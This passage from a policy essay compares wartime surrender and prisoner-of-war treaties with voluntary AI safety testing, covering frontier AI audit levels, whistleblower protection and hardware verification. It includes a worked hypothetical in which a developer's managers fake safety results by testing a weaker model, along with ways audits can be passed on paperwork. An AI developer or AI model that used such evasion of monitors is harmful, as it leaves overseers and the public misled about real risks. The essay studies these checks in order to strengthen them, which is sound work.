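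Supporters of the humanization view can explain the Vietnam decision as a sign of progress, but then they have to treat the later decision about al-Qaeda as a break with it. Peeler gives one explanation for both. North Vietnam and the Viet Cong held American prisoners, so the United States had a strong reason to set an example it hoped they would follow. He predicts that the United States will deny prisoner-of-war status when an enemy holds few Americans and can do little to retaliate, and he explains the al-Qaeda decision this way.

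This is a good explanation of the contrast, and Peeler tested it on a hard case, since humane treatment of prisoners has a long history in American law and military training. But it rests on two wars fought by one country, decades apart and under different governments. The decisions also concerned the legal status of people already captured. Denying al-Qaeda members prisoner-of-war status did not permit American soldiers to shoot them as they surrendered, and the rule against doing so applies to wars with armed groups as well as between states. Peeler's cases are therefore better evidence that governments treat captives reciprocally than they are for premise 3, which is about whether captors accept a surrender at all.

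His later writing broadens the claim. *Reciprocity Without Retaliation* (Articles of War, 2026) accepts that the Geneva Conventions abolished the formal requirement of reciprocity. He now emphasises a looser kind, in which a state shows restraint because it expects respect from allies and the public over time, and he also counts recognising an enemy's humanity as reciprocity. His example of reciprocal restraint is the Supreme Court's decision in *Hamdan v. Rumsfeld* (2006), which applied minimum standards of humane treatment to a conflict with a non-state group. The decision seems to fit Meron's view at least as well, because al-Qaeda was not offering the same treatment in return. If both retaliating and refusing to retaliate count as reciprocity, it is hard to see what evidence could contradict the theory.

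Much of the disagreement disappears if we separate what the law requires from why people obey it. Meron's side is right that a captor's duty does not lapse when the enemy cheats. Peeler is probably right that governments find the duty easier to honour when they expect something in return, which fits Morrow's finding that states tend to answer violations in kind. Premise 3 therefore reasonably describes what can happen in war, although the law rejects it as a justification. Watts's warning that perfidy can permanently end humane exchange is likewise about how enemies might behave rather than what they are entitled to do.

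### What others owe a developer

Most voluntary AI arrangements have no equivalent of the captor's duty. An evaluator that loses trust in developers can stop reviewing their reports, a government can ignore their test results, and an honest developer can stop letting outsiders in if it decides that openness no longer earns it trust. Because none of them would be breaking a rule, premise 3 is stronger for AI than for war.

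The looser kind of reciprocity that Peeler describes seems to fit developers well. A company that opens its records to an evaluator gets no immediate favour from the people who read the results, but it may hope that over several years regulators will treat it more fairly and customers will prefer it. If a competitor's lie makes outsiders sceptical of every safety report, that hope becomes less realistic. Even a developer that has lost no customers may then decide that openness isn't worthwhile.

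However, losing trust is much less serious for an honest developer than for an honest soldier. A soldier may die if a captor doesn't believe him, while a developer may have to pay for another test or delay a release, and the public could benefit from either. Merely refusing to take a developer's word also doesn't wrong the developer. In this respect, a safety report is more like a flag of truce than a surrender. Under American military doctrine, a flag of truce signals a request to talk but does not oblige the enemy to stop firing.

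Developers have some disclosure duties even when a competitor is dishonest. Large developers must still comply with California's SB 53, for example, although it does not require them to give outside evaluators access.

### A narrower fourth premise

The original premise 4 treats safety statements too much like signs of surrender. A developer's record, the time available for checking and the possibility of partial trust all give outsiders choices that a captor may not have. These choices are of less use for claims about a company's internal safeguards, which outsiders can rarely check without its help. The comparison also has to allow for the fact that soldiers must accept a genuine surrender even after the enemy has cheated, while people can usually leave a voluntary arrangement when they like. The premise can take account of both points:

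4. Where outsiders cannot easily check developers' safety statements and are free to stop relying on them, voluntary testing and disclosure depend on trust in those statements, much as quarter would depend on trust in signs of surrender if soldiers had no duty to spare prisoners.

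## How a shared arrangement can outlast a deceiver

Every army at war breaks the prisoner-of-war treaties to some extent, yet the treaties have lasted for more than a century. Morrow argues in *The Institutional Features of the Prisoners of War Treaties* (2001) that they last because states designed them to cope with cheating and false alarms. Voluntary AI testing has few of these design features so far.

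### How the prisoner-of-war treaties cope with violations

A government at war cannot see into the enemy's prison camps, and its own commanders miss much of what happens on the battlefield. It may also misread what it does learn. During the Second World War, for example, US submarines sank Japanese ships carrying American prisoners, so American torpedoes killed some of the prisoners who died in Japanese custody.

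Suppose two armies both try to obey the rules, but each month there is a 5% chance that one of them receives a false report of a violation. If they answer every apparent violation in kind, the chance that a feud starts within a year is 46%. The feud is hard to stop, because each act of retaliation is a real violation, which the other army answers with its own.

Even a minor violation can start a series of reprisals. After the Allied raid on Dieppe in 1942, the Germans learned that Canadian soldiers had broken the rules by tying some German prisoners' hands. Germany responded by binding Commonwealth prisoners, and Britain then retaliated against Germans it held.

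Morrow argues that states should ignore small violations and respond only to large ones. This stops most feuds before they start, but it also lets a state cheat a little without being punished. Punishments therefore have to be harsher. If a state punishes only one violation in five, the harm from each punishment must be more than five times what the violator gains from a violation.

Both sides also need to know in advance which violations are large, so the treaties set one detailed standard before any war begins. The rules were vaguer in the First World War, and governments had to negotiate the details while fighting. Prisoners ate worse food than in the Second World War, and captors often forced them to do war work. A state's refusal to ratify a common standard also gives early warning that it may not intend to follow it.

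A neutral monitor reduces false alarms. If the two armies in the example wait for a monitor to confirm each report, and the monitor confirms one false report in ten, the chance of a feud within a year falls from 46% to about 6%. Neutral states and the Red Cross do this work in prison camps, but only if the captor lets them in. Japan kept the Red Cross away from Allied prisoners in the first months of the Pacific war. The Allies took months, and in some cases years, to learn how Japan was treating the prisoners.

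Monitors can't follow soldiers into battle, so the treaties rely mainly on each army to punish its own offenders. An army usually knows better than its enemy who shot a prisoner, and it can arrest him. The enemy can usually retaliate only against prisoners who had nothing to do with the killing, which gives their comrades a new grievance. But many offenders escape punishment, and self-policing fails completely when a government wants its soldiers to kill prisoners.

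Morrow shows that the treaties have the features his theory predicts, which is weaker evidence than a test of whether each feature works. One of his cases helps separate the threat of retaliation from other motives. Nazi Germany mistreated the Polish soldiers it captured in 1939. Britain warned it to treat Poles later captured from units fighting alongside the Western Allies as well as it treated British prisoners, and it did. Nazi racism applied to both groups of Poles, but only the second had a protector that held large numbers of German prisoners.

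### Two treaties after a deception

After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors discovered that Iraq had a secret nuclear weapons programme. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons, had been inspecting Iraq for years. Iraq had done some of the secret work in buildings next to those the inspectors visited at Al Tuwaitha, a research centre with three declared facilities.

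Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and colleagues (2010), in *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol*, mainly blame the rules. Inspectors checked whether Iraq's declaration was correct, meaning Iraq could account for the material it had declared, but did little to check whether it was complete. On routine visits, inspectors could go only to agreed points inside declared facilities, and Iraq did not have to tell them about a new plant until 180 days before nuclear material arrived there.

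States strengthened inspections instead of deciding that they were worthless. In 1997 the IAEA's board approved the Model Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors access to every building at a nuclear site and information about everything from uranium mines to waste. It also lets them take environmental samples elsewhere.

Sampling had already helped inspectors expose a false declaration in North Korea. In 1992, the country said it had separated less than 100 grams of plutonium, all in one campaign, but samples from its equipment indicated several campaigns. The inspectors could not force North Korea to correct its declaration. It then refused a special inspection, and the United Nations Security Council failed to make it comply.

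Each state chooses whether to adopt the protocol. According to the IAEA, 144 had it in force by 30 June 2025. Iran signed it in 2003 but applied it only voluntarily, and the IAEA (2025) stopped all verification there when Israel attacked in June 2025. Even when a state accepts the protocol, the IAEA takes time to reach its fullest conclusion about peaceful use. According to a 2026 EU statement, it has done so for 75 states and is still evaluating 63.

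The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 also survived a major deception, but its members never agreed on inspections. The Soviet Union joined the convention but secretly ran a vast weapons programme. In 1979, anthrax leaked from a Soviet weapons plant in Sverdlovsk and caused an outbreak, according to NTI, a nonprofit that works to reduce nuclear and biological threats. Ward (2004) writes that revelations about the Soviet and Iraqi programmes helped persuade states to begin talks on a stronger system in 1994.

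SIPRI, a Swedish peace research institute, counts 24 meetings of the negotiators between January 1995 and August 2001. They produced a draft, but the United States rejected it in 2001 and the talks collapsed. The convention still has no formal verification system, according to the encyclopedia article *Biological Weapons Convention*.

Exposed cheating prompted both sets of talks, so it can't explain why only one succeeded. One difference is that the IAEA already had inspectors whose powers states could extend, whereas the biological convention had none. Biology is also harder to inspect. A nuclear weapon needs uranium or plutonium, which inspectors can measure, but NTI points out that any country with a developed drug industry could make biological weapons. Dando and Whitby (2025) quote the American ambassador, Donald Mahley, giving a similar reason for rejecting the draft.

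Politics mattered too. Rosenthal and colleagues credit American leadership for much of the nuclear protocol's success, and the United States agreed to accept all its measures, though as a nuclear power it did not have to. Iraq had just lost a war and could not obstruct the talks, whereas Russia, which inherited the Soviet biological programme, was still a major power. The United States also feared that biological inspections would reveal its own biodefence work.

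Ward thinks the biological weapons talks had a badly flawed mandate and could have led to a text that harmed the convention. The CBW Conventions Bulletin (2001) argued that even the draft's mild inspections would have made violators less confident of keeping their secrets. Both could be right, because inspections that violators can't predict may deter some of them, but weak inspections can also falsely reassure people, as they did in Iraq. The convention's survival is poor evidence that trust recovered, because without inspections its members have few chances to discover cheating.

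AI partly resembles both cases. Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips, which inspectors could count. But safety test results are computer files that a company can alter or hide, and it may guard them as closely as a government guards its biodefence work.

### Stronger checks on AI developers

An outside auditor could be the neutral monitor for AI developers. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose four levels of audit:

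- In a limited audit, auditors spend a few weeks or months testing a model and reading selected documents. They take most of the company's statements at face value, so they cannot detect intentional concealment.
- In a moderate audit, they spend months repeating a sample of the company's tests, interviewing staff and confirming that they have the same model that customers use. They can catch carelessness and cherry-picked results, but they still assume that nobody is actively deceiving them.
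- In a high-assurance audit, they have continuous access for years and can examine anything. They can catch most concealment.
- In a very-high-assurance audit, several independent teams use tamper-evident records and surprise inspections to catch even a well-funded deceiver.

Brundage and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that limited audits were already possible and that moderate ones could be ready by the middle of the year. They thought the two higher levels might be possible in 2027 if companies and governments soon invested heavily in them.

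A good auditor is of little use if the company can replace or silence it. According to Stan, each company will hire its own auditor under the White House accord, and Anthropic can end METR's access. Brundage and colleagues propose standard contracts to stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, and waiting periods before people move between auditors and developers. They also want a body that can withdraw an auditor's accreditation, modelled on the American board that oversees accounting firms. Someone other than the developer would have to pay for high-assurance audits. The accord's deadlines don't require any of these measures.

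A government monitor does not depend on the company it monitors, but it may depend on politicians. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported in November that staff at the federal AI testing centre, which is meant to be an independent part of the Commerce Department, were reporting informally to a White House office. If an administration wants an AI company to succeed, or wants to punish it, outsiders may doubt the centre's findings about that company even when they are accurate.

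SB 53 already penalizes false statements about catastrophic risk even if nobody gets hurt, much as Corn proposes penalizing attempted perfidy. But the state may not learn of a false statement unless a whistleblower reports it.

In 2024, the OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million in shares by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, argue that American law still protects AI whistleblowers poorly. They say California's SB 53 covers safety warnings only when they concern catastrophic risks. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments to the law narrowed who qualifies for protection.

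A federal bill from May 2025, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would protect employees who warn of a "substantial and specific" danger, even if nobody has broken the law. Two senators proposed nearly the same text in June 2026 as an amendment to a defence bill, but it was still a proposal in August.

Incident reporting already exists too, under SB 53 and the White House task force's demand. Applying Morrow's advice about small violations, regulators could ask a company that promptly reports a minor incident to fix the problem, and save penalties for serious harm or concealment. If they punish every report, companies will have a reason to look less carefully for incidents.

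Checks on computing hardware are mostly still at the research stage. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes three kinds that states could use to verify an agreement. Chips could keep secure records of what they run. Network devices could record data passing between chips, so that inspectors could compare it with the developer's account of its work. Sensors could measure a data centre's power use to check whether the declared work accounts for all of it. Some chips already have relevant security features, but Baker and colleagues expect that cheats could get round all three checks until researchers make substantial progress.

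Baker and colleagues also propose interviews, whistleblower programmes and intelligence gathering, which need less new technology. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that interviews and whistleblower programmes could be ready within a year, and that AI systems that could examine secret data and reveal only a conclusion are one to four years away. The draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) combines whistleblower protection with separate checks by individual states, so nobody has to rely on a single monitor.

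### What the checks cost

Brundage and colleagues roughly estimate that a limited audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, a moderate one $1 million or more, and the higher levels several million dollars a year. These sums are small for a large developer. Staff time would add to the cost, as would repeat audits, which are needed because a change to a model can make the findings out of date within days or weeks.

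Secrecy may be a bigger obstacle than money. An auditor who can detect a hidden training run can also learn how a company trains its models, and a thief could steal that information from the auditor instead of the company. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material to only a few auditors, on company premises and under strict confidentiality agreements. This protects secrets, but it means fewer people can notice a mistake or contradict a dishonest colleague.

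A company can also pass an audit on good paperwork. An auditor with a checklist can confirm that the company has a safety policy, a committee and the right signatures without learning whether anyone ignored a failed test. The IAEA's inspectors in Iraq had the same problem when they accounted for declared material while the secret programme continued nearby. Volkswagen's cars passed emissions tests because the company knew what the tests would look like. Auditors can make such deception harder by choosing their own tests and keeping some of them secret.

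### A false account of testing

Suppose developer A's safety framework requires 40 tests before a release, and its new model fails six. Managers have staff run those six tests on an earlier, weaker version of the model, which passes them. Developer A then tells its auditors that the new model passed all 40.

In a limited audit, the auditors would probably accept this account. Their own tests might reveal that the model is dangerous, but they would not necessarily learn that A had lied.

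In a moderate audit, the auditors would repeat some of the 40 tests on the new model. Five tests chosen at random would have a 58% chance of including at least one of the six failures, and ten would have an 85% chance. These figures assume that a repeated test gives the same result and that A cannot choose the sample. If A could choose it, the auditors might find nothing. If A had lied about only one test, a random sample of ten would have a 25% chance of including it, so auditors should always repeat the most important tests.

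A whistleblower could catch what the auditors missed. If four employees know about the switch and each has a 10% chance of reporting it, there is a 34% chance that at least one will. If better legal protection raised each person's chance to 25%, the chance of at least one report would rise to 68%. Together with repeating ten tests, this would give a 95% chance of exposing the lie, if the employees decide independently of each other and of what the auditors find.

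Secure chip records could show that A had run the six tests on a different model, but developers and auditors cannot yet rely on such records. Incident reports would help only if the released model did something the tests had supposedly ruled out, and by then it might already have harmed someone.

A fine would have to be large to deter A. Suppose releasing the model on time is worth $20 million, which A keeps even if someone exposes the lie. With a 95% chance of exposure, a fine alone would have to exceed $21 million to outweigh the gain. Under SB 53, the fines would total at most $6 million, even if a court counted each of the six false results as a separate violation. Losing customers might deter A more.

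When the auditors find a mismatch, they should first ask A to explain it, because someone may have mislabelled a file. If A quickly corrects an honest mistake and repeats the tests, other developers should not treat it as deception. In this case, internal messages show that managers switched the models on purpose. The auditors should publish that finding and tell the regulator. A should discipline the managers, but senior leaders may have been involved, so outsiders should not rely on A's word that it has done so. Outsiders should also ignore A's test results until an auditor that A did not choose has repeated all 40 tests.

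The other developers should keep up their own testing and keep their auditors. Retaliation in war at least puts pressure on the enemy, but weaker testing at developer B would not punish A and would put the public at risk. B should search its own records for tests run on the wrong model, much as Anthropic searched its records after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident. It should then let its auditors repeat ten randomly chosen tests.

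Passing a check could restore trust in B. In the earlier example, an official who learned that A had misled people raised their estimate of the chance that B was also misleading people from 14% to 37%. If B passes a check that catches 85% of deceivers and never accuses an honest developer, the estimate falls to about 8%, below the original 14%. If B refuses the check, the official has reason to become more suspicious, although B may be refusing because it is worried about its trade secrets.
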